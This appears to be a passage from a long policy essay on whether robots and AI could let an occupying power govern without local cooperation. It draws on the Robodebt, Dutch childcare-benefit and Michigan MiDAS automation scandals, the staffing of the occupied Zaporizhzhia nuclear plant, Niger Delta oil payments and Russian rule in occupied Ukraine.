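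At that price, an occupier could afford to outlast insurgents even in a place of little value to it. Its remaining costs would be materials, electricity, chips, batteries, and protection for the factories and transmitters. Its remaining staff would mostly decide questions such as what counts as an offence and whether a flagged man is the right one. Some would also have to explain those decisions to the population, unless the occupier used software for that too.

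The gap between today's robots and these is large, but robot missions in Ukraine quadrupled in nine months, and manufacturers there are already working on automatic routing, loading and unloading. An occupier will probably have the most trouble getting robots to handle people, because Ukraine's robots almost never do it.

### Who can switch the fleet off

The occupiers of the Ruhr lacked the 70,000 skilled railwaymen they needed. A robot force would need perhaps 1,430 technicians, few enough to bring from home, so local workers would lose most of their leverage over the occupier. Some of that leverage would pass to the suppliers of the machines, AI models and networks. Few of these suppliers would live in the occupied city, and many might live outside the occupier's country too.

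Starlink is the clearest example. Ukrainian units received robots without Starlink terminals in 2025, and the platoon commander who spoke to LB.ua called such robots rubbish. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack by naval drones. Ukraine's offensive in the autumn of 2026 relied heavily on Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, and any large power planning to run robots abroad would probably want its own too.

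An occupier would also depend on its parts suppliers. KSE Institute urges investors to reduce Ukraine's reliance on Asian suppliers of microelectronics, motors and sensors. An occupier can stockpile motors, but if it loses a quarter of its fleet each month, it will use them up quickly.

AI suppliers may object to how a government uses their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

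The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

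Anthropic's objection to surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have protected a foreign population. But the case is directly relevant to occupation by machine, because a company that can change or withdraw a model has some of the power to refuse cooperation that Sharp attributed to officials and policemen, and it can refuse at every checkpoint at once. Governments can reduce that power by running models on their own computers, keeping several suppliers or punishing companies that refuse, although somebody still has to update the models when insurgents find a weakness.

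A government that owned all of this would depend on a few thousand engineers, most of them its own citizens. They would be much harder to replace than checkpoint guards, but easier to pay well and to watch. Danish and French resisters could appeal to local policemen as neighbours. Insurgents against this government would have to persuade engineers who might never have seen the occupied city, or break into the network those engineers maintain.

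## Automated welfare decisions in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

A robot at a checkpoint needs an official or a program to decide whom it should stop. Much of ruling consists of such decisions, including who is wanted, who gets a pension and who owes money, and until recently clerks made nearly all of them. In the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan gave a large part of this work to software. All three had good registers and dealt mostly with people who were willing to cooperate, so an occupier would find the same work harder.

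### Australia's Robodebt

Australia reduces many welfare payments when a recipient earns money, and calculates the reduction separately for each fortnight. Recipients reported their own earnings. The tax office also had figures from employers, but often only a total for the year. Officials had long compared the two and investigated the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files each year, checking with the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

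The scheme that Australians call Robodebt began in July 2015. The government planned to use it to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three tax years with as few officials as possible. If someone did not answer the department's letter, or could not explain the mismatch, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings. Wherever that average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the person had a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty.

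Recipients had to prove such debts wrong up to five years after the event, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department also left its phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. The royal commission that investigated the scheme gives these details in its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives the arithmetic for one recipient, Deanna Amato. She earned $24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012. In February 2012 she began a full-time course, and from 21 March she qualified for a student benefit. Almost six years later, the department worked out what she owed:

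1. $24,811 divided by 366 days is $67.79 a day.
2. Fourteen days at that rate come to $949.05 a fortnight.
3. An official replaced the earnings she had reported in each of seven fortnights with $949.05.
4. On that income she would have qualified for very little, so the software calculated that she had been overpaid by $2,924.28.

This was more than the $2,882.20 she had received for the whole period, because the calculation also started her payments two weeks too early. In fact she had been overpaid by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by $486.64 in two others. She had evidently earned most of her wages before she was a student. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, points out that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

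Amato didn't know about the debt until January 2019, when her accountant told her that the department had taken her tax refund. The department's letters had gone to an address she left in 2014. When she phoned, an official corrected the starting date but kept the average, and she still owed about $2,500. After she sued, the department wrote to the café and her bank. Both answered within two weeks, and the debt fell to $1.48. Officials had handled her file at several points, but they were instructed to trust the average.

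The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The scheme also saved less labour than planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

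### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their costs, and checked afterwards. It used a risk model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications to choose whom to check. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body of constitutional lawyers, reported in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that citizenship was one of the model's many indicators.

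The model only picked the files, and most of the damage came from a rule that the tax office applied next. Parents who could not document the hours of care or their own share of the cost had to repay the entire year's benefit, even if only a small part was in doubt. Some owed about €30,000 for a single year, and the office could go back five years. In one investigation, officials assumed that 80 percent of recipients were cheating and stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, but found no fraud.

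Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. In 94 percent of cases the label was unjustified, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents why. Some of these parents may still have cheated, but the office could not show which ones.

*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 inquiry report of the Dutch House of Representatives, describes a blacklist that made matters worse. The list mixed confirmed fraudsters with people whom investigators had cleared and people nobody had investigated. About 4,500 employees could consult it, and the benefits office used its entries to stop or refuse payments.

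More than 69,000 people later applied for compensation, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal. By the end of 2025, the state had paid out over €1.7 billion, or about €40,400 for each parent it recognised as a victim, which suggests roughly 42,000 victims (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 60 percent of them received the flat minimum of €30,000, and in July 2026 the government was answering questions about whether it had paid some parents too much (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

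### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to find people who claimed unemployment benefits while working. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in eight weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her $600 a week for all thirteen weeks, so she appears to have hidden wages in the five weeks when she earned nothing.

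The agency sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. According to Bridge Michigan, the state designed the system to run without human oversight.

State reviewers later found that 93 percent of the fraud findings they checked were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The computer had made these findings alone, the Associated Press (2017) reports. Where staff had taken some part, reviewers reversed 47.5 percent of the first 14,454 cases, and 72 percent of those reversals were due to averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, but the two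 groups of cases could have differed from the start.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2015 to November 2019 | About 2012 to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| People | About 433,000 | 25,000 to 35,000 labelled malicious or grossly negligent | About 40,000 |
| Money | A$1.76 billion wrongly claimed | Over €1.7 billion in compensation by the end of 2025 | State penalty fund grew from $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016 |
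| Error found | Debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis | 94% of labels unjustified | 93% for the computer alone, 47.5% with staff |
| What ended it | Two court cases and the government's own legal advice | Lawyers, journalists, MPs, the ombudsman and a court reversal | The agency stopped after claimants sued |

All three agencies made the same mistake of filling gaps in their records with an assumption that went against the person, then treating a failure to reply as proof. A wrong decision placed almost no burden on the agency, while the person had to find old payslips, hire a lawyer or pay what the agency demanded.

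### How the errors came to light

Officials were the first to object. In 2014, lawyers at Australia's social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left averaging out and said no new law was needed. In 2017, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax office wrote a memo about serious problems in the benefit system. The memo changed nothing, and parliament did not see the full text until December 2020.

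Outside checks did little better for years. Members of an Australian tribunal cancelled individual debts because average income doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages in others, which was easier because nobody published the rulings. In 2017, after a good deal of input from the department, the Australian ombudsman said that the system raised accurate debts. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

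Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, but the Australian government kept raising debts from averages alone for almost three more years. In September 2019, while Amato's case was pending, the government's chief legal adviser concluded that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the case, and in November it stopped raising debts on that basis.

An occupied population would have few of these channels. It would have no vote, and the Australian royal commission was an election promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Local newspapers would need the occupier's permission to publish, though foreign ones might still report on the system. If software had replaced the clerks, no official would be left to write the memo. Courts are the most likely exception, because an occupier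 can open its own courts to the people it rules. Israel's Supreme Court has heard petitions from Palestinians in the occupied territories since soon after 1967, but its judges belong to the occupying state and often defer to the army on security.

Local collaborators used to provide another way for complaints to reach the occupier. A mayor who needed his neighbours' goodwill had reason to report that a ration list was wrong. An occupier that replaced him with software might no longer hear such complaints.

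### Would an indifferent ruler care?

An occupier might not mind being unjust, so it matters whether errors would hurt it in other ways. Suppose it sends out demands for money by machine. Each one earns it, on average,

*p × D − c − e × F*

where *D* is the sum demanded, *p* the share that people pay, *c* the cost of making the demand, *e* the proportion of demands that are wrong, and *F* what each wrong demand later costs the ruler. Automation makes *c* very small. Whether people really owe the money affects the result mainly through *F*.

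Robodebt's average demand was about A$4,070 and brought in about A$1,730. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation plus costs, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Refunds and the two settlements come to roughly A$3,260 for each of the 433,000 people. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) gives a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion, but that appears to include about a billion dollars that the government claimed but never collected. The scheme lost money because people could take the government to court. If no court can hold an occupier liable, *F* is close to zero and the occupier earns nearly as much from a false debt as from a real one.

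An occupier would find it harder to escape the damage to its information. The Dutch blacklist was unjust, and it also identified fraudsters poorly. An occupier that kept its list of suspected insurgents the same way would send its robots to the wrong houses and leave the actual insurgents free. If it then trained its next model on those arrests, the model would learn to repeat the mistakes.

People also learn to avoid a system that makes bad decisions. Some Australians confirmed their yearly income online, as the letter told them to, and the department averaged that figure to calculate a debt. People treated this way have good reason to tell the authorities as little as possible.

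Despite these errors, Australia and the Netherlands kept collecting taxes and paying pensions, partly because only a small part of the population was affected. An occupier that treated everybody this way would have more trouble, but it could limit the damage without granting anyone a right of appeal. It could thoroughly investigate 1,000 randomly chosen decisions each month, which would measure the error rate to within about three percentage points. However, the investigators would need somebody to tell them the truth. Amato's employer answered within a week, but Michigan's agency often struggled to get weekly wage figures even from employers who had no quarrel with the state.

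### What a 2026 model would have changed

None of this software resembled the AI of 2026. Robodebt's central calculation was a division. A current model could read scanned payslips, notice that a yearly total included months before a student's course began, write to the employer and phone the student in her own language. It could do this for every file at little cost. That would have prevented the error in Amato's case and many of the wrong findings in Michigan. Slowness, misreading and too few staff to investigate exceptions are no longer good reasons to doubt AI administration.

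A better model might have made less difference to the decision to launch Robodebt. It would have flagged the conflict between income averaging and the law, but the department's lawyers had already done so.

There is still little evidence on how newer AI performs when governments use it to decide cases. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day, while a separate evaluation at the business department found no evidence of higher productivity. Both studies were published in 2025, and officials still made the decisions in both. That year Deloitte delivered a review of the software that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work, and the review cited nonexistent studies and contained an invented quotation from the judge in Amato's case. An academic spotted the errors, and Deloitte refunded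 part of its fee. Models have improved since, but these errors were also discovered because an outsider could read the document and complain.

Albania gave an AI system the highest title of these cases. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a system called Diella as minister for public procurement, to keep corruption out of government contracts. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the state's online portal, where it answered questions and helped people obtain official documents. It was still doing that work when it was appointed, and was to start judging tenders in stages. Rama remained legally responsible for it. In December 2025, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that built Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Software can't take bribes, but it still depends on tender conditions and data supplied by people who can.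 For an occupier, Diella shows that AI can serve willing citizens in their own language, using existing registers.

An AI that reads records better also can't supply a fact missing from them. Matthew Chaplin, a student with a casual job in a grocery shop, had payslips that ran from Monday to Sunday, while his benefit fortnights began on a Thursday. Officials had the payslips but not his timesheets, so they could not always tell which fortnight he had earned the money in. In the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), five judges decided that in such cases the income counts in the fortnight when he received it. Until 2020 officials had instead made an educated guess using a method called income apportionment, which the ombudsman later found unlawful, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). A more capable model would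 have made a better guess, but establishing the answer would have required the shop's timesheets or cameras that recorded when Chaplin was at work.

An occupier could collect that kind of data on everyone, which is probably its best way to make up for missing records, but this works less well against people who lie. The Michigan agency that had accused thousands of honest claimants later paid out up to $8.5 billion on probably fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021, while blocking an estimated $43.7 billion more, according to Michigan Public (2021). Those fraudsters only wanted money, whereas shopkeepers, doctors and landlords under occupation might all give false information because they think it is right, and AI would help them forge the documents. An occupier can force people onto its registers by withholding pensions or medicine, as Russia has done with passports in occupied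 Ukraine, but people who register under pressure can still lie about where their sons are.

### An appeal that people would trust

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that governments publish their rules and algorithms and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. AI could provide the reviews and explanations at little cost, because a second model could consider every appeal within minutes and explain the result in the local language. Publishing the algorithms is riskier for an occupier, because insurgents would study them to avoid detection. An audit body would have to be independent of the government it audited.

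*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch 2025) argues more broadly that neither courts nor governments can hold autonomous AI to account, even in authoritarian states. Its reason is that law deals with persons who have intentions and fear penalties, and an AI agent is not one of them. The three welfare cases give some reason to doubt this. Amato sued the government that used the software, and the government had to repay her. She did not have to show what the software intended. The more likely difficulty for an occupied population is that the machine's owner refuses to be sued.

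AI appeals could still earn some trust if people saw their neighbours get a pension restored or a fine cancelled. That seems achievable for pensions and permits, where the occupier also gains from correct decisions. It is much less likely for a man the system has flagged as an insurgent, because the occupier would not want to show him the evidence, and he would be asking one of the occupier's machines to overrule another.

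## The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and Niger Delta oil: production without willing locals

People who cannot appeal an occupier's decisions can still refuse to work for it, as Ruhr miners did in 1923. This hurts the occupier only if it needs their work. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, Russia replaced a large skilled workforce with a smaller one by coercing some of the old staff and sending its own. In the Niger Delta, Nigeria's government relies on income from oil that hardly any of the inhabitants help to produce.

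### Staffing an occupied nuclear plant

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors and a capacity of 5.7 gigawatts. Russian forces have controlled it since 4 March 2022, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has kept inspectors there since September 2022 (IAEA, 2024). The inspectors cannot enter some parts of the plant, and security personnel have sometimes stopped staff from talking to them openly.

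The plant had about 11,500 employees before the war, most of them working for Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company. Russia set up its own operating company and told the employees to join it. A source at Energoatom told AFP that employees would lose their jobs if they missed a series of deadlines for taking a Russian passport and signing a contract, according to the Manila Bulletin. The last deadline was 1 January 2024. A month later, the plant told inspectors that no Energoatom workers remained and that everyone on site had Russian citizenship and a Russian contract. The IAEA (2024) reported to its governing board that the plant then had 4,500 staff, about 2,000 of whom were present each day. Some had come from Russia. The total later rose to about 5,000, according to the IAEA.

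Russia also used violence. The Ukrainian organisation Truth Hounds counted at least 78 employees whom the occupiers had illegally detained and abused, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026). Energoatom has documented 14 employees in long-term detention, ten of them serving sentences of five to 25 years. At least one man who refused to cooperate died after a beating in a police station.

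Ukraine and Russia disagree about how many qualified operators remain. Energoatom says the plant now has 22 licensed specialists, the only people authorised to operate the reactors, down from 159. Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor, told inspectors at one point that it had approved 91 of 143 applicants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Energoatom presumably doesn't count people approved only by Russia. In 2025 inspectors found at least three authorised people in each of the six control rooms. Filling those 18 posts day and night takes at least 72 people, so Energoatom's 22 could not do it alone.

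The plant also extended its operators' authorisations to all six reactors and gave them simulator training for units they had not worked on, as the IAEA's *Update 211* (2024) describes. In April 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the plant "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". In cold shutdown the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is below boiling point, but pumps still have to remove heat from the fuel.

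### What the war would have stopped anyway

The Zaporizhzhia plant has generated no electricity since September 2022, when far more of its Ukrainian staff still worked there. Most of its problems since then have obvious military causes, and only some come from the loss of staff.

| Problem | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little cooling water to run the reactors | War | The Kakhovka dam broke in June 2023; the cooling pond fell from 16.67 metres to 13.43 by August 2025 |
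| Unreliable outside power | War | One working line in 2025, against ten before the war; 28 total losses of power by late November 2026 |
| Incomplete maintenance | Both | Shortages of spare parts and of staff |
| Slow clean-up of a boric acid leak in unit 6 | Missing staff | Before the war, a dedicated department did this work |
| Weak training | Missing staff | People in 119 of about 260 posts at the training centre in early 2024, half of them new |

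The water shortage alone would prevent normal operation. After the dam broke, the plant drilled 11 wells, which supply roughly 250 cubic metres an hour, enough for its six reactors while they are shut down. A single running reactor of this size typically evaporates around 2,000 cubic metres an hour. The plant has designed a pumping station that could supply one or two reactors, but expects to build it only after the war, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025).

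Rostekhnadzor and plant officials told inspectors in June 2025 that they would have to solve the water and power problems before restarting any reactor, according to the IAEA's *Update 297* (2025). They did not list staffing as a condition, but the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine counts the lack of qualified Ukrainian personnel among the reasons against a restart. Nobody can tell yet whether the new workforce could run six reactors, because the war would have kept the reactors shut even with the old workforce.

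Russia is nevertheless preparing to run the plant. Rostekhnadzor has issued operating licences for units 1, 2 and 6, and the operators expect one for unit 3 in March 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). Interfax's *Russian oversight service licenses Zaporozhye NPP to operate 1st reactor unit* (2025) reports that the first licence, issued in December 2025, runs for ten years. The operators say a licence does not guarantee a restart.

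For now, staff struggle to keep the plant's fuel cool. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its last outside power line and switched to diesel generators. To save diesel, staff turned off the site's heating and ran the reactors' cooling pumps only periodically (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). Crews repaired the line on 5 December under the ninth local ceasefire that the IAEA had arranged (Xinhua, *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed*, 2026). The plant again draws its power from Ukraine's grid (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid*, 2026).

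After more than four years, Russia still depends on electricity from the country it is fighting. Ukrainian workers repaired the same line after an earlier break, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026). Ukraine can hardly threaten to cut off the power, because an accident would poison its own land and people. The plant's staff had a similar problem with striking. Miners in the Ruhr could strike and leave the coal in the ground, but somebody has to cool the nuclear fuel whoever is in charge, and most of the plant's workers live next to it, in the town of Enerhodar.

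Russia also had better replacement staff than most occupiers would have. Rosatom, its state nuclear company, runs reactors of the same Soviet design at home, so its engineers had less to learn than the French railwaymen sent to the Ruhr. AI trained on a plant's manuals and sensor records might give other occupiers some of this advantage, but it could not have refilled Zaporizhzhia's reservoir or protected its power lines.

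### Oil that needs few local workers

Once a company has drilled its wells and laid its pipelines, a few thousand technicians can keep a lot of oil flowing. The company can bring them and their equipment from anywhere, and on deepwater fields they load tankers at sea. In the 2000s, oil brought Nigeria about 95 percent of its export earnings and most of its government revenue, while the industry employed well under 1 percent of the country's workers.

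Nigerians could put little pressure on a government with this kind of income by refusing to work. In July 1994, oil workers went on strike against the military ruler Sani Abacha, who had jailed the apparent winner of the previous year's presidential election. Oil exports fell but did not stop. Abacha dismissed the union leaders, and the strike collapsed after about two months.

Peaceful protest achieved more in Ogoniland, a small part of the delta, where Shell stopped producing in 1993 after mass demonstrations against pollution and poverty. But the government could pump oil elsewhere, and in 1995 it hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists.

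The pipelines were a better target for armed groups. Shell's main joint venture alone had about 6,000 kilometres of pipelines and smaller flowlines, much of it in swamp and forest. From early 2006 the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta, a loose alliance of armed groups, blew up pipelines and kidnapped foreign oil workers. In June 2008 its fighters reached Shell's Bonga platform, 120 kilometres offshore, and stopped production there for several days.

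Other people tapped the pipelines and sold the oil, often with help from soldiers and officials. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2009 that thieves took about 150,000 barrels a day. A committee appointed by the Nigerian government put the losses from attacks and theft at nearly $24 billion for the first nine months of 2008.

### Paying the fighters

The government first tried force. In May 2009 the army attacked the camp of the militant commander Government Ekpemupolo, known as Tompolo, and thousands of villagers fled. A month later, President Umaru Yar'Adua offered fighters who handed in their weapons an amnesty, training and 65,000 naira a month, then about $430. About 26,000 people signed up at first, and the number later rose to 30,000.

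The state oil company also hired former commanders to guard pipelines. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that four of them together had contracts worth almost $40 million a year. Tompolo's was the largest, at $22.9 million.

| Period | Approximate output (million barrels a day) | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.5 | No amnesty programme |
| Mid-2009 | 1.7 | Amnesty offered in June |
| 2010–2012 | 2.4 | Stipends of about $150 million a year; pipeline contracts of almost $40 million |
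| May 2016 | 1.4 | Government had ended the contracts and cut the amnesty budget by 70 percent |
| September 2022 | 0.9 (crude only) | New pipeline contract for Tompolo's company, reportedly worth about $110 million a year |
| 2025 | 1.5 (crude only) | Pipeline contracts continued |

An extra 500,000 barrels a day at $80 each is worth $40 million a day, so a year of stipends cost less than the value of four days of that output. Training and administration made the amnesty programme's budget several times larger, but it was still only a few percent of the value of the extra oil.

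The amnesty accounted for only part of the recovery. Two large deepwater fields, Agbami and Akpo, were increasing production at the same time, and together they could pump more than 400,000 barrels a day. Stronger evidence of the payments' effect came in 2016. President Muhammadu Buhari had let the pipeline contracts lapse and was cutting the amnesty budget, and prosecutors had charged Tompolo with fraud. A new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, then blew up an undersea export pipeline and several other installations. The government restored much of the money, attacks became rarer, and output recovered. Talks with community leaders and military pressure may also have helped.

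In 2022, theft and years of low investment pushed output to its lowest level in decades, and the government turned to Tompolo again. Within weeks, officials announced that an illegal four-kilometre pipe had been found running from the Forcados export terminal out to sea. Tompolo's company said its men had found it. The pipe had operated for about nine years without the navy stopping it. The state was paying Tompolo for restraint and also for local knowledge that its own forces lacked or had reasons not to use.

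People in the delta can vote in Nigeria's elections, their states receive at least 13 percent of the revenue from their oil, and Goodluck Jonathan, who comes from the region, became president in 2010. A population under foreign occupation would have no such share in power or revenue, and an occupier might find it harder to make a deal with people whose grievance was its presence. As in the delta, though, some inhabitants could still wreck the few installations that supplied the occupier's income, even if it did not need their work.

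Robots could make guarding cheaper than paying. The robot force costed earlier for a city of one million, with 5,000 posts and one operator for every ten machines, came to about $700 million a year. Spread along Shell's 6,000 kilometres of lines, that force would put one machine every 1.2 kilometres, but it would cost more than Nigeria spent on the amnesty and the contracts in a typical year. Guarding would cost less than paying at the $53 million imagined for robots that other robots build and repair. Both figures assume paved streets and few losses, and machines in the delta would need to fly or float.

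### How far machines had replaced workers by 2026

Mining is already fairly close to production without local workers. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in north-western Australia and controls much of the operation from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. It still employs thousands of people at the mines, many of them to maintain the equipment.

Factories have automated most where they make large numbers of the same thing. For years, robots at the Japanese company FANUC have assembled other robots for weeks at a time with almost nobody present. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 whose main lines run day and night without production workers, and says the factory can make ten million phones a year. Companies around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the International Federation of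 Robotics.

These machines mostly repeat a known task in a building designed for them. Humanoid robots are meant to do more varied work, but the research firm Omdia estimates that makers shipped only about 13,000 in 2025. In one of the longest industrial trials, humanoid robots loaded metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. In 2026 people still did most of the repairs, changeovers and construction, even at highly automated sites.

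An occupier could therefore run a new mine or a purpose-built factory today with a small imported staff. It would have much more trouble with an old steelworks, a city's water pipes or a damaged nuclear plant, where each repair is different. Advances in AI are helping more with diagnosing such faults than with fixing them by hand.

### From oil states to AI

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from oil or other outside sources instead of taxes on its people's work. A government that needs taxes has reasons to educate its people, keep them healthy and bargain with them. A government with oil money can buy support and pay soldiers without taxing its people. Michael Ross calculated in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil-producing developing countries were 50 percent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers, and more than twice as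 likely to have civil wars.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between natural resources and autocracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over long periods, in some cases since 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

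Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the oil comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect companies to stop hiring junior workers, then replace more senior ones. Once AI does most of the valuable work, governments and companies earn their income from machines and lose their main reason to invest in ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states that no longer need their citizens. AI could have this effect across nearly every industry everywhere, whereas oil affects one industry in some countries.

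Drago and Laine argue that strong institutions can prevent this outcome, and they cite Norway as evidence. They want to spread control of AI widely and strengthen democracy before people lose their economic importance. An occupied population usually starts without such institutions.

The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument, because they suggest that usefulness alone doesn't give people leverage over a ruler. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait but have little political influence, since employers can replace them and governments can deport them. Citizens do much less of the work but receive generous benefits. To have leverage, people must also be hard to replace, as the Ruhr's miners were for France, or the ruler must need them for some other reason, such as their loyalty. Automation would weaken the leverage of both miners and migrants. It would not by itself end a ruler's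 ties to its own citizens, but an occupier has no such ties to the people it has conquered.

### When a population has nothing the ruler wants

Automation also reduces what an occupier gains by holding people in the first place. A rough way to write its yearly gain from a territory is

*R + N × (y − g) − S*

where *R* is the value of the land, resources or military position, *N* the number of inhabitants, *y* what the occupier takes from each person's work, *g* what it spends on governing and serving each of them, and *S* the damage they do.

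Suppose each person in a city of one million produces $10,000 worth of goods a year and the occupier takes a third, about the share Germany took from France in 1941. The occupier gains about $3.3 billion, more than the $2 billion that 20,000 imported police would cost. If machines at home can make the same goods for a tenth of the price, its share is worth only $330 million. Cheap robots would then make the city easier to hold but also less valuable to the occupier.

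This should make conquest for the sake of labour and industry rarer, and it strengthens Brooks's case against Liberman on whether conquest is profitable. Conquest would still offer minerals, farmland, ports, a buffer against an enemy, or prestige for a leader who wants a lost province back. An occupier with these motives has much less reason to look after the inhabitants. In the formula, once *y* is below *g*, the occupier gains by spending less on each person or by having fewer people, which in practice means neglect or expulsion.

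Rulers have acted on similar reasoning before. Between 1968 and 1973 Britain removed all the Chagos Islanders, between 1,500 and 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a base on Diego Garcia. The base's operators brought in workers from elsewhere, many from the Philippines. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers who want land tend to get rid of the people on it, whereas other colonisers want the local people's labour. In South Africa, apartheid governments forced millions of Black people to move, but the mines and factories could not run without Black workers. Those workers' unions became an important source of pressure for change, which would have been much weaker if robots had worked the mines.

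The inhabitants would still have some protection, because expelling a million people causes outrage abroad, sends refugees into neighbouring countries and gives everyone who remains a reason to fight. An occupier may also want them to stay for political reasons, such as supporting its claim that they belong to its nation.

The most hopeful possibility is that automation also makes people very cheap to look after. If machines grow the food and AI does most of the work of doctors and teachers, even an occupier that cares only slightly about its reputation could afford to provide food, health care and schooling. But it might still not provide them. The UN's environment programme reported in 2011 that families in one Ogoni community were drinking from wells where benzene, which causes cancer, was more than 900 times the recommended limit. Nigeria's government had earned tens of billions of dollars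 a year from oil for most of the previous decade, but the main clean-up did not begin until 2019.

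## Russian rule in occupied Ukraine since 2014

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, including the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. It took Crimea and part of the Donbas, the industrial east, in 2014, and a broad strip of the south and east in 2022. It has to pay pensions, run schools and police several million people there, many of whom never wanted its rule. It governs with online registers, monitored phone networks and blocked websites as well as soldiers, much as a power with AI might. But the territory borders Russia and most people there speak Russian, which are advantages such a power could lack.

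### Willing institutions in 2014 and reluctant ones in 2022

In Crimea, Russia took over a working administration. Ukraine was in political crisis, and most of the peninsula's officials, police and security officers went over to the new authorities. Eurozine's *Terror, collaboration and resistance* describes how Russia annexed Crimea almost without violence, then absorbed its legal and administrative system within weeks. The new authorities repressed mainly pro-Ukrainian activists and Crimean Tatars, and won over much of the rest of the population with promises of a better life.

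In the Donbas, Russia concealed its control by ruling through local people. It backed separatists who proclaimed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk, and secretly sent troops when the Ukrainian army tried to retake them. In *Education as a Weapon*, the Ukrainian editor Andrey Dikhtarenko tells Turkova that the first government in Luhansk included only one Russian citizen, a general who served as defence minister under a false name. But every local official had advisers from Moscow. In his view, Russia used local officials because it wasn't confident that it could govern alone and was still denying that it had occupied anything.

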